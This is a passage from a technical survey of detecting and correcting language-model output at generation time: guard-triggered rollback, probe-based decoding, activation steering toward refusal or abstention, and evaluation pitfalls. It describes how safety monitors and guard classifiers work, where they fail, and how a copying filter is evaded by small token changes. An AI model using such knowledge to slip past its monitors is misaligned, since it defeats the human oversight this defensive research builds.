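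Value-filtered decoding saves computation by drawing more candidates only after a rejection. Its probe reads the activations a candidate produces, so the base model has to process each candidate before the probe can score it. If the first candidate passes, this adds almost no computation, because the model would have processed that token next anyway. Rejections become frequent at strict settings. With α = 85%, allowing up to 80 candidates instead of 40 reduced the speed on HH-RLHF from 45 to 40 tokens per second, with no clear improvement in safety or helpfulness.

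LettucePrevent can skip the detector whenever the most probable token's probability exceeds a chosen threshold. This saves the most time on text where the model often assigns high probability to its top token, but it lets through every false statement that the model generates with high probability. The only setting that significantly reduced unsupported claims ran the detector at every step, which made generation take more than eight times as long.

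## Stopping, rolling back and regenerating after an alarm

A system that intervenes only after an alarm leaves most responses unchanged, but by the time it acts, the model has already written the faulty text. The developer has to decide whether the user may see that text, how much text to delete, and what to change on the next attempt.

### Showing text at once or holding it back

Chat services usually display each token as soon as the model generates it. If a detector fires on text that is on the screen, the software can remove the text, but the user may already have read it. A buffer avoids this by displaying each token only after the model has generated several more.

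*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety system around such a buffer. In the main tests, CARE hides the latest 40 tokens. Every 20 tokens, a separate classifier, called a guard model, checks the user's request and the whole response so far. If it raises an alarm, CARE deletes the hidden tokens, restores the language model's internal state to the point before them, and generates 40 new tokens. It makes up to five attempts.

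Suppose a harmful passage begins at token 101. CARE displays that token when the model writes token 141, so the guard can catch the passage at token 120 or 140. An alarm at token 120 removes everything after token 80, while one at token 140 removes everything after token 100, just enough to remove the whole passage. If a sentence at token 60 announced a list of dangerous instructions, that sentence stays either way, and the model will probably start the list again.

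At 50 tokens per second, a 40-token buffer delays the first visible word by 0.8 seconds. A longer buffer gives the guard more evidence and lets the software roll back further, but the user waits longer. If another program receives the response, the software can often buffer the whole response, because nobody is watching the text appear.

### Stop, abstain, correct or roll back

Stopping takes the least work. It suits faults that get worse as the text continues, such as dangerous instructions, but it leaves the user with a fragment and doesn't remove anything already displayed.

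Abstaining replaces the whole response with a statement that the system can't answer. This avoids fragments, but the user loses a complete answer with every false alarm. Obeso and colleagues tested a system that declined to answer whenever its probe raised an alarm, and it lost more than half of its correct answers.

The model can correct a mistake in the text by leaving it in place and adding a sentence that retracts it. This is the natural choice when the user has already seen the mistake. However, the mistake stays in the prefix, so it continues to influence later tokens.

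Rollback also removes the mistake from the prefix. It is the only one of these actions that can produce a complete response without the mistake, provided the model can write something better from the restart point.

### The arithmetic of retries

Let q be the share of continuations from a given prefix that are bad. The detector catches a share r of the bad ones (its recall) and raises false alarms on a share f of the good ones. The software generates continuations until one passes. Each try passes with probability

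a = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − f)

The average number of tries is 1/a, and the share of accepted text that is bad is q(1 − r)/a. With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the results depend heavily on the prefix:

| | 30% of continuations bad | 95% of continuations bad |
|---|---|---|
| Tries that pass | 69.5% | 14.3% |
| Accepted text that is bad | 4.3% | 67% |
| Average number of tries | 1.4 | 7.0 |
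| Nothing accepted after five tries | 0.3% | 46% |

In both columns, passing the detector divides the odds that a text is bad by (1 − f)/(1 − r), which is 9.5. The odds fall from 3:7 to about 1:22 for the first prefix, and from 19:1 to 2:1 for the second. More retries make it more likely that some text eventually passes, but they don't lower the odds that it is bad.

Raising the detector's recall to 99% would reduce the share of bad text among accepted continuations of the second prefix to 17%, but the software would need 17.5 tries on average. Going back further can reduce the number of tokens generated. For example, if deleting 20 tokens returns the software to the 95% prefix and deleting 60 returns it to the 30% prefix, then with the original detector the short rollback generates about 140 tokens before an attempt passes, and the long one about 86.

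The formula assumes that the detector's error rates are the same for every prefix. In practice, a detector may misclassify a whole topic as harmful. If that topic is medicine, the detector will reject nearly every retry on a harmless medical question, and the user may get no answer even after many attempts.

### How far to go back

The arithmetic suggests that rollback distance matters more than the number of retries. CARE's results mostly support this. Hu and colleagues tested CARE with Qwen2.5 7B on BeaverTails prompts. Without intervention, 12.28% of responses were harmful. With rollback and plain resampling, where the model retries with the same settings, 10.06% were still harmful.

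So about 82% of the harmful responses were still harmful after up to five retries. If every retry were equally likely to fail, that probability would be 96%, since 0.96⁵ is about 0.82. These prefixes resemble the second column of the table much more than the first. The estimate treats the alarm and the final verdict as equivalent, which is reasonable here because the same classifier gave both. But using the same classifier for both also means that the harm figures may be too optimistic, as with the reward scores for ARGS.

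Hu and colleagues then compared longer buffers with more retries, using a different kind of retry that asks the model to criticise its own text. The harmful share levelled off at about 4.5% with a 20-token buffer and up to 28 retries, but fell to about 1% with a single retry and buffers of up to 60 tokens.

The plateau shows that the retries were not independent. If they had been, 28 retries would have left only about 0.6% of all responses harmful, even if each retry failed 90% of the time. One likely reason for the plateau is that the guard reads the displayed text as well as the buffer. The software can't delete harmful text once it has left the buffer, so the guard may reject every replacement because of that earlier text.

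The self-criticism also goes into the buffer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance. A 20-token buffer has room for little more than an apology, while a 60-token buffer also has room for a new direction. The waiting time for the best result, about 120 tokens, is puzzling too. It is twice the longest buffer, which would mean an average of one rollback per response, but the rate in the main test was less than half of that. The 120 tokens may be a maximum rather than an average.

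Factual errors often need a shorter rollback. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DSVD*, monitor a model with small probes on all its layers and delete about ten tokens when the combined score exceeds 0.5. They chose this design because errors seem easier to detect after the model has written them. In a test on Vicuna 7B, a probe that read only the question predicted with an AUC of 0.65 whether the model would answer science questions correctly, while a probe that read the response reached 0.87. On two other datasets, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.77 and from 0.68 to 0.76.

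This does not show how many tokens recognition takes, but Guo and colleagues also found that their detector placed errors slightly after their true position on average. In "located in New Zealand", for instance, "New" could still lead to New South Wales, so the detector needs the next word to identify the error.

On those science questions, accuracy changed little as the rollback distance varied between 2 and 20 tokens, and every setting beat ordinary greedy decoding. This is compatible with the result from CARE. A wrong name can be a local mistake in an otherwise sound sentence, so rolling back a few tokens is enough to remove it, but a harmful answer usually follows from an earlier decision to help with the request.

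### Finding the place to restart in code

A program can fail long after the mistake that caused the failure. If line 2 creates a list incorrectly and line 9 crashes when it reads the list, rewriting line 9 will not help. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose where to restart generation in such cases.

One system generates a program one line at a time and checks the unfinished code after each line. It temporarily completes open blocks so that the code can run, looks for syntax errors and repetition, and runs the example tests that come with the task. Only these checks trigger a revision. The system then goes back to the location of the reported error, unless that location is unusable or has already failed twice in a row. In those cases, it goes back to the statement where the model was most uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is the highest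 next-token entropy in the statement.

In the most useful comparison, CodeLlama 7B had a budget of 1,536 tokens per task, including deleted tokens. The tasks came from HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, and CodeForces2305, which has 90 harder ones. Separate hidden tests determined the final result.

| Strategy | HumanEval solved | Average tokens | Average rollbacks | CodeForces2305 solved |
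|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again after a failure | 23.2% | 1,224 | none | 2.2% |
| Return to the reported error | 32.3% | 935 | 72 | 2.2% |
| Return to the error, then to the most uncertain statement | 41.5% | 644 | 13 | 4.4% |

Restarting from the beginning did worst. It discards correct lines along with the faulty one and uses most of the budget to rewrite them. Always returning to the reported error also wastes computation, with 72 rollbacks per task. The software needs to roll back just far enough to remove the cause of the failure, and the full method seems to do this more often. On CodeForces2305, the difference is only two tasks, with four solved instead of two.

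Of 1,346 rollbacks to an uncertain statement on HumanEval, 226 had a reported error line, and 86% of those landed within three lines of it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from leaving a spot that had repeatedly failed, regardless of where the software went instead. A comparison with rollbacks to a randomly chosen earlier line would help to separate this effect from any benefit of using uncertainty to choose the line.

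A second test on HumanEval removed parts of the system. Ordinary decoding solved 23% of tasks, and checking the code without rolling back solved 25%. Rollback solved 27% when guided only by uncertainty and 33% when guided only by the checks. The full system solved 39%. The checks therefore contribute most, and uncertainty is useful mainly for choosing where to roll back to after a check fails.

Uncertainty can also miss some kinds of error, because a model can make them with high confidence. It averaged 1.85 at syntax errors, but only 0.94 where the code used an undefined name and 0.83 where the code read past the end of a list. Wu and colleagues compared eight measures of uncertainty and found none that was always best. The two that needed five extra passes of the model had no consistent advantage over those computed from a single pass. All the results come from single runs, so the small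 differences between measures may be due to chance.

### What to change on the retry

Rollback alone has no effect under greedy decoding, so the retry has to differ in some way. Sampling introduces some variation, but at low temperatures the most probable continuation is still chosen most of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply the weight of a failed branch by 0.9 after each failure. This penalty is mild. Under greedy decoding, a token twice as probable as the next most probable one would have to fail seven times before the other was chosen. Removing the penalty lowered the share of solved tasks from 39% to 37%.

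CARE changes the context instead. After an alarm, its introspection step gives the model the request, its own response, and an instruction to write a brief self-criticism beginning with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". CARE puts this criticism at the start of the new buffer, and the model continues from there. The next table compares this method with plain resampling and with versions that use only one part of the instruction. Quality is the response's win rate against GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4o.

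| Change after rollback | Harmful responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.3 |
| Opening phrase only | 6.09% | 55.2 |
| Request for self-criticism only | 5.79% | 54.7 |
| Both (introspection) | 4.53% | 56.0 |

By the same calculation as before, each introspective retry fails about 82% of the time, compared with 96% for plain resampling. Over five attempts, introspective retries rescue most of the harmful responses, while plain resampling rescues fewer than one in five. The exact wording of the apology matters little, since replacing it with "...wait" gave 4.44%.

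Traces of the process are visible in the examples printed by Hu and colleagues, although they describe it as invisible to the user. When one user asks how people stage car accidents to extort money from drivers, the response breaks off mid-sentence, apologises for a "previous response" that might be misused, and advises drivers on avoiding the scam. The user never saw the text the apology refers to. In another example, a user asks how to find out where a girl he likes lives, and the answer contains three such apologies. Introspection is thus partly a correction written into the response, and a finished product would probably need to hide the self-criticism. The apology might also make the classifier more lenient, which would exaggerate the gain in safety.

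Another option is to apply one of the reweighting methods only after an alarm. Hu and colleagues tried this with ARGS and with a form of contrastive decoding that subtracts the logits of a model without safety training.

| Method | Harmful: used on every token | Quality: used on every token | Harmful: used after an alarm | Quality: used after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | 6.55% | 0.01 | 4.57% | 49.6 |
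| ARGS | 11.59% | 53.1 | 6.59% | 56.2 |

The collapse of contrastive decoding is an extreme case because, at the strength used here, the method relies entirely on the ratio between the two models' probabilities, without first filtering out absurd tokens as DExperts does. ARGS is the fairer test, and waiting for an alarm improved both the safety and the quality of its output.

### Replacing and repairing factual errors

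DSVD changes both the search and the scoring. After deleting the suspicious tokens, it uses beam search to produce five candidate continuations of 20 tokens. It then chooses the one with the highest value of

Σ [log p(token) − α log(probe's error score)], with α = 0.1

The second term favours candidates with low error scores. In one example, the model has to decide whether someone in Mumbai would call a certain plant an eggplant. With greedy decoding it answers yes, but with DSVD it goes back, writes that people in India commonly call the plant "brinjal", and correctly answers no.

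To train the probes, Guo and colleagues had to find the error in each wrong answer without human help. At every position, they calculated how likely the model was to write the correct answer from there. They marked the position with the highest probability as the error, because that was the model's best chance to get the answer right. The next table shows scores without and with DSVD. The TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

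| Model | TruthfulQA | SciQ (science questions) | EntityQuestions | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.9 → 48.4 | 59.8 → 61.8 | 29.3 → 30.7 | 32.6 → 33.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.7 → 52.3 | 65.1 → 66.4 | 36.6 → 37.1 | 35.9 → 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.4 → 28.9 | 72.0 → 72.7 | 26.1 → 26.9 | 25.6 → 28.1 |

Apart from Llama 2 on TruthfulQA, the gains are small. DSVD can only help if the model ranks the right answer among its leading continuations. Setting α to zero lowered scores by less than a point on most tests. Replacing the probes with an alarm triggered when the two most probable tokens had similar probabilities lowered scores much more, and Llama 2's TruthfulQA score fell to 29.2, below its score without any intervention. As in the tests on code, uncertainty was a poor way to decide whether to revise.

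*Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) repairs small parts of a response instead of deleting everything after an error. It scores each candidate token without a trained detector, by combining the token's probability with the similarity between its activations and the average of the earlier tokens' activations. It rejects tokens that score below 0.4 and groups accepted tokens into segments, which it also scores. It keeps segments above 0.75, discards those below 0.55, and repairs the rest. A repair replaces the lowest-scoring token and its two neighbours, with up to three attempts.

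These scores measure whether a token fits the surrounding text, not whether it is true, so a wrong date may score as well as the right one. Local repair also keeps later segments that the model wrote after the old wording. If a repair changes a company's name, the next sentence may still describe the first company.

Even so, Token-Guard did well on questions about supplied texts. With Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) averaged 51.0 over seven datasets, compared with 34.7 for the best alternative. Part of the gain comes from its prompts, which specify the form of the answer for each dataset. On two of the datasets, removing these prompts lowered the average F1 from 56.2 to 43.9, and removing the token scores lowered it to 37.3. With a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama, however, Token-Guard scored 15.7 on RAGTruth, a dataset with long source texts, while asking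 the model to reason step by step scored 32.7.

*Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) also revises only the suspicious tokens, using a tree search over alternatives. It reports higher factual accuracy and less computation than methods that generate several complete responses and look for agreement among them. The paper points out that agreement doesn't help when the model confidently repeats the same false claim. Resampling after an alarm has the same weakness.

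### When to give up

Every system needs a limit on retries, and what it does at that limit can matter more than the number of retries. In the 95% example above, 46% of cases have no accepted text after five tries. If the system displays its last attempt anyway, 82% of users see bad text. If it declines to answer, 36% see bad text, 18% get a good answer and 46% get none.

CARE continues with the response after its last failed attempt, so it can't guarantee a safe result. Hu and colleagues suggest that it could refuse instead. Token-Guard returns "cannot answer" if the complete response still scores too low after two rounds of revision. DSVD makes one replacement per alarm and then continues, which keeps the amount of computation predictable but can leave the error in place. The code system stops when it reaches its token limit and returns whatever program it has.

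A refusal is the better default when a fault could do serious harm. But users will find a refusal the most annoying outcome when a harmless request triggers false alarms, so a developer should count refusals separately from successful corrections.

### Latency and quality

The published overhead figures are not directly comparable, but they show which designs are practical in a live conversation. In Self-Refine, an older method in the table, the model writes a complete response, criticises it and rewrites it.

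| Method | Cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| CARE with plain resampling | 66 tokens of waiting | Immediate display |
| CARE with introspection | 57 tokens of waiting | Immediate display |
| DSVD, no rollbacks | 5% to 7% more time per token | Greedy decoding |
| DSVD, ten rollbacks | 19% to 21% more time per token | Greedy decoding |
| Self-Refine | 425% to 441% more time per token | Greedy decoding |
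| Token-Guard | 113 seconds instead of 10 | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Code rollback with uncertainty | 47% fewer tokens | Starting again |

In CARE, introspection has a shorter wait than resampling because it needs fewer retries. These figures count only tokens, not the time the guard takes. The guard has 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model it checks, and runs every 20 tokens. The token counts for code likewise leave out the time spent running tests after each line. DSVD's probes, by contrast, use activations the model has already computed, so monitoring adds little time.

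Hu and colleagues also tested a lower-overhead version that rolls back once, applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the response, and stops checking. The average wait fell from 58 tokens to 40, probably because the software no longer has to hold back text after the rollback. The harmful share fell from 4.57% to 3.54%, but quality dropped from 49.6 to 45.4 because the intervention affects everything after the alarm. At weaker settings, the version that kept checking was safer.

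## Changing a model's internal activations when a detector fires

Unlike rollback, activation steering can alter the rest of a response without deleting any text. It takes little extra computation, but its side effects are hard to predict.

### Making and adding a steering vector

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Every layer reads a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and adds its own results to it. The last hidden state determines the logits. To make a steering vector for refusal, a developer collects prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, records the hidden state at the last token of each, and subtracts one average from the other:

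v = mean of h over refused prompts − mean of h over answered prompts

*AlphaSteer* (2025) describes this recipe. During generation, the software adds the vector to the hidden state at one or more chosen layers:

h′ = h + αv

The constant α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, with averages of (5, 1) for refused prompts and (1, 0) for answered ones. The steering vector is their difference, (4, 1). With α = 0.5, the hidden state (1, 0) becomes (3, 0.5), halfway to the average for refused prompts, and all later layers use the changed numbers. Developers often compute a separate vector for each layer and add it at every token. A small α may do nothing, and a large one can make the text incoherent.

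### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI; Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early method for making models more truthful. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The team trained a linear probe on every head of LLaMA 7B to tell true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Many probes were no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. ITI selects the heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token, shifts their outputs in a direction associated with true answers.

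ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. Because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, the team also measured whether the answers were informative, and found some tradeoff between truthfulness and helpfulness. The gains were smaller on three benchmarks that were not used for training.

ITI uses probes to choose where to intervene, but the direction in which it shifts the activations is a separate choice. Li, Patel and colleagues compared two options, the probe's own weights and the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. According to the summary in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), the mean difference worked much better.

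### Steering only after an alarm

ITI steers every response. Doing the same with a refusal vector makes the model refuse harmless requests too. In an example from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), a steered model declined to name two countries that use the euro.

Their method, CAST, uses two vectors. The condition vector c detects a type of prompt, and the behaviour vector v causes the refusal:

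h′ = h + f(h) αv, where f(h) = 1 if the similarity between h and c exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The similarity measures how closely the hidden state lines up with the condition vector. The team built the condition vector from 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless prompts, averaging activations over each whole prompt. For the behaviour vector, they combined 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of helpful replies, and averaged activations over the openings only. CAST uses the direction along which the combined examples vary most, rather than a plain mean difference. An automatic search then picks the layer and threshold for the condition. It also picks whether the similarity must be above or below the threshold, because at some layers a low similarity indicates a harmful prompt.

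With the condition in place, the model answered the question about the euro, but it listed the European Union as the first country. The condition can prevent an unwanted refusal, but a small model may still answer incorrectly.

CAST adds the behaviour vector at every token after its condition is met. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) computes one of its gates at the last token of the prompt and reuses that value throughout the response. Such a gate cannot react when a harmless prompt leads to a response that turns harmful partway through. Token-level methods, which *GAPS* (2026) refines, recompute a gate between 0 and 1 at each step and multiply the vector by it.

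When a detector fires mid-response, steering may work better if the software first rolls back the faulty text. The detector's layer also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bajwa and Poesio detected high-stakes requests best at layer 20 of 32, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. By the time a detector at layer 20 fires, the model has already computed layers 6 to 10 for that token, so the software must either start steering at the next token or recompute the current one.

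### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Using an existing linear probe's weights as the steering vector can go wrong, as the two-number example shows. The averages differ by (4, 1), but suppose the standard deviation among prompts of the same kind is 4 for the first number and only 0.5 for the second. The second number then separates the groups better, even though its averages differ by less.

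If the numbers vary independently, the standard formula for the best linear probe divides each number's mean difference by its variance, which gives weights of (4/16, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4). With normally distributed numbers, this probe has an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for a score based on the mean difference. If refusal depends only on the first number, however, the probe's weights are a much worse direction for controlling it, because a push of length 1 along them raises that number by 0.06, compared with 0.97 along the mean difference.

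Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a large λ gives the mean difference. They compared all directions at strengths that caused the same KL divergence on unrelated text, to keep a direction from scoring better just because it disturbed the model more.

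In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean-difference directions had AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference. The best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness, but worked about as well for sentiment.

The mean difference is a sensible first choice for steering, but it does not always steer best. Bajwa and Poesio found that a trained probe detected best and a mean difference steered best for deception and high-stakes requests, but they found the reverse for sycophancy. They suspect that the reversal came partly from their training data.

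Steering with a probe's weights can also work well in one model and fail in another. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. In OLMo 3.1 32B, adding the probe's direction to the activations raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. The probes predicted about as well in Gemma 4 31B, but strong steering in either direction lowered the share and often made the text degenerate.

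### Code fences and invented entities

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared an easy case with a hard one on Gemma 2-2B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 2 billion parameters. In the easy case, the model always wrapped JSON in code fences (lines of three backticks that mark a block of code). The researchers subtracted the output weights for the backticks from those for an opening brace, which gave a direction that distinguished fenced from clean output. Adding this direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every response, and all the JSON was valid with correct answers. None of 100 random directions or 10 directions made from unrelated pairs of tokens had any effect.

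These controls rule out the possibility that adding any vector of that size would work. However, the direction comes from the output weights of the two competing tokens, so adding it near the last layer is close to editing their logits. An instruction in the prompt also removed the fences every time, and a token mask could do the same.

Questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", were the hard case. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUC of 1.000. Galeone and colleagues built two detecting directions. They used mean activations for the first. For the second, they took the output weights of cautious first words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted those of confident ones, such as "Paris". They also built a refusal direction by this second method, using words such as "cannot" and "Yes". The word-based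 detecting direction was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, at an angle of about 83 degrees.

The steering results were mixed:

- The direction from mean activations made the model refuse less and invent more.
- The word-based detecting direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% of 100 questions, with no false refusals on 50 real ones.
- Amplifying an internal feature that responds to unknown names by up to 50 times did not change refusals.

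The title's "failed control" therefore overstates the failure of the second direction, which prevented more than 40% of the inventions. Galeone and colleagues do not report how often random directions of the same size produced refusals, so it is less certain than in the code-fence test that the particular direction mattered.

### The 15-degree rotation

To combine detection with control, Galeone and colleagues rotated the word-based detecting direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

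d = cos(15°) × detecting direction + sin(15°) × the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it

The weights are 0.97 and 0.26, so the new direction is still mostly the old one. They tested it on 115 new questions.

| Type of question | Number | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausible but invented facts | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
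| Well-known facts | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure facts | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real names that sound invented | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

Steering clearly increased refusals of invented questions and did little harm on real ones. The table does not show that the rotation helped, because it lacks a comparison with the unrotated direction. An earlier test on 20 invented questions did include one, and the model refused 85% at 0 degrees and 90% at 15 degrees, a difference of one question.

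The angle between the detecting and steering directions is also limited evidence, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Galeone and colleagues' two detecting directions are 83 degrees apart, although both detect almost perfectly. The team also tested whether the angle predicts how well a behaviour can be steered and found that it does not. The detecting direction they built from activations was close to perpendicular to the steering direction even for code fences, which were easy to remove. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle to Gemma but refused all the invented questions without steering.

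The two cases differed in whether the direction that controlled the behaviour also detected it. The code-fence direction did both, but the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUC of only about 0.7. A developer can find out whether a direction does both only by testing it.

### No corrected answers in seven models

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) pursued the harder goal of turning wrong answers into right ones. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions each and computed a direction from the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. They then added this direction to the models' activations at six strengths, three positive and three negative. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

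The test's design limits how far this result generalizes. The main test changed activations in one layer at one position, just before the first token of the answer, whereas ITI changes many attention heads at every token. Six of the seven models were base models, and five had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest models answered between 10% and 21% of the questions correctly, so they probably did not know most of the answers, and a steering vector cannot supply a missing fact. The test also counted only correct answers as successes, so changing an invented answer to "I don't know" would still have counted as a failure.

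Roy and colleagues also tried the final layer and sampled decoding, and again corrected no mistakes. This is surprising for sampling, because drawing a new answer at random usually corrects a few mistakes even without steering. They do not report how often steering changed the answers, so it may have been too weak. They acknowledge that the intervention may have been badly calibrated and that other forms of steering might work.

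They also compared their probes with output confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Probe AUC | Confidence AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
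| Pythia 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better for the five larger models. The gap for Pythia 6.9B is 0.157 in the abstract, but the AUCs in the table differ by 0.101. For Qwen, the gap is 0.087 in the text and 0.081 in the table. The table's figures are safer to use because they follow from the AUCs beside them. Confidence's advantage may not carry over to long answers, where Obeso and colleagues' probes did much better than uncertainty measures.

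Roy and colleagues argue that a probe still has one advantage, because it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. Their confidence score needs a finished answer, but the entropy of the first token is available as early as the probe's score.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker tested steering on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity, and measured abstentions as well as corrections. They steered three models along the mean difference in activations between questions the model could not answer correctly in six attempts and questions it could. To separate uncertain from confident errors, they checked how often the model gave the same wrong answer across samples.

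Steering turned many uncertain errors into abstentions but few confident ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, abstention rose by 44 percentage points on uncertain errors and 5 points on confident ones. A random direction with the same side effect on unrelated text raised abstention on uncertain errors by only 7 points. The same kind of vector was nearly useless for correcting errors. Even among questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one sample, steering corrected only 3% to 11%, compared with 6% to 9% for a random direction.

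They then used a probe to decide which questions to steer. The table shows the increase in abstentions in percentage points. The last column is for constant steering weak enough to lose as few correct answers as gated steering.

| Model | Uncertain errors: constant | Uncertain errors: gated | Correct answers: constant | Correct answers: gated | Uncertain errors: weaker constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
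| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 29 | 7 | 2 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 25 | 3 | 0.8 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 17 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 15 |

The target set in advance was to keep at least 80% of the gain at no more than half the cost, and the gate met it only in Qwen. At equal cost, the gate still caught more uncertain errors than constant steering in all three models, though the advantage was small in two of them. A gate based on first-token entropy met the target only in Llama, so neither trigger was consistently better.

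### Unreliable effects and damage to the text

A steering vector can change how a model judges deception in text without much changing how deceptive its own replies are. Bajwa and Poesio found that, on test data unlike the training data, steering towards deception changed the model's yes-or-no answers about whether a conversation was deceptive. Another language model rated the deceptiveness of the steered model's own replies, which moved by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. On one dataset, the strongest settings lowered the coherence of the replies to about 3 and 4 out of 10.

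One sycophancy vector had almost no effect at half strength. At full strength, it raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.4 but lowered coherence from 9.2 to 4.2. At double strength, coherence fell to 1.0. These ratings come from 24 replies per setting, and nobody checked the rating model against human judgments. The experiments only tried to induce unwanted behaviour, whereas a safety system has to suppress it.

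Steering towards one property can change others. In Jung and colleagues' stories, steering towards social events also affected how often characters' feelings and the outside world changed. At the highest strength, 8 of 100 stories contained disruptive repetition and 7 contained no events at all. A random direction also reduced the share of social events at high strengths, so comparing steered text only with unsteered text is not enough. In *Angular Steering* (2025), by contrast, random directions had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models.

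Tan and colleagues, cited in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), found that for some concepts, steering produced the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers a partial way to identify a bad vector before using it. Each pair of training examples gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering is more likely to work when the individual differences point more closely in the same direction as the average.

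Moving a hidden state along a linear probe's weights raises that probe's score by construction, so a rise in the detector's own score is not evidence that the intervention worked. *RAPTOR* (2026) pushed its probes' scores to the chosen extreme almost every time, but still needed a separate evaluation of the text because the scores did not guarantee good output.

### Using the detector as a trigger

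If steering along a detector's direction fails, the detector may still be accurate enough to trigger a different action. Triggering only requires a score that separates good cases from bad ones, whereas steering also requires a direction that affects the computation producing the behaviour.

On Galeone and colleagues' first set of questions, the probe's AUC was 1.000, so some threshold separates all 50 invented entities from all 50 real ones. A system that displayed a fixed message, such as "I can't find any record of this", whenever the score crossed that threshold would have handled every question in the set correctly without a steering vector. Most of the invented names were easy to recognise as invented, so a developer would have to test the probe on harder questions before relying on it.

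The same detector could trigger a rollback, a handoff to a stronger model, or a document search before the model answers. Roy and colleagues suggest using their probes for document search and abstention. But just before the first token, those probes had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.66, so they would miss many wrong answers or flag many correct ones whatever action followed. These low AUCs are a better reason to doubt the probes as triggers than the failure of steering is.

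## Testing whether an intervention changed behaviour as intended

Most of the interventions described above lower the detector's score almost automatically, so a lower score shows only that the software is running. The developer needs other evidence that the responses improved and that the detector helped cause the improvement.

### Defining the behaviour

The developer should define the unwanted behaviour in words that a person could apply without seeing the detector's output, such as "the reply insults the customer". If the definition were "the reply scores above 0.6", any intervention that lowered the score enough would count as a success, even if the replies were still insulting. It also helps to decide in advance how to count borderline cases and how large an improvement would justify using the intervention.

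Even an exact rule can fail to capture the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a mask to stop a model from copying its training data. At each step, the mask forbids any token that would complete a run of ten tokens found in that data. It looks up each run in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. The version they tested covered only runs that occur at least ten times in the training data.

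The experiments used GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public. Each test gave the model 50 tokens from a training document and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text. The mask made the continuations less similar to the originals, but near copies remained because changing about one token in ten is enough to get past the mask. The model would misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", and then carry on copying.

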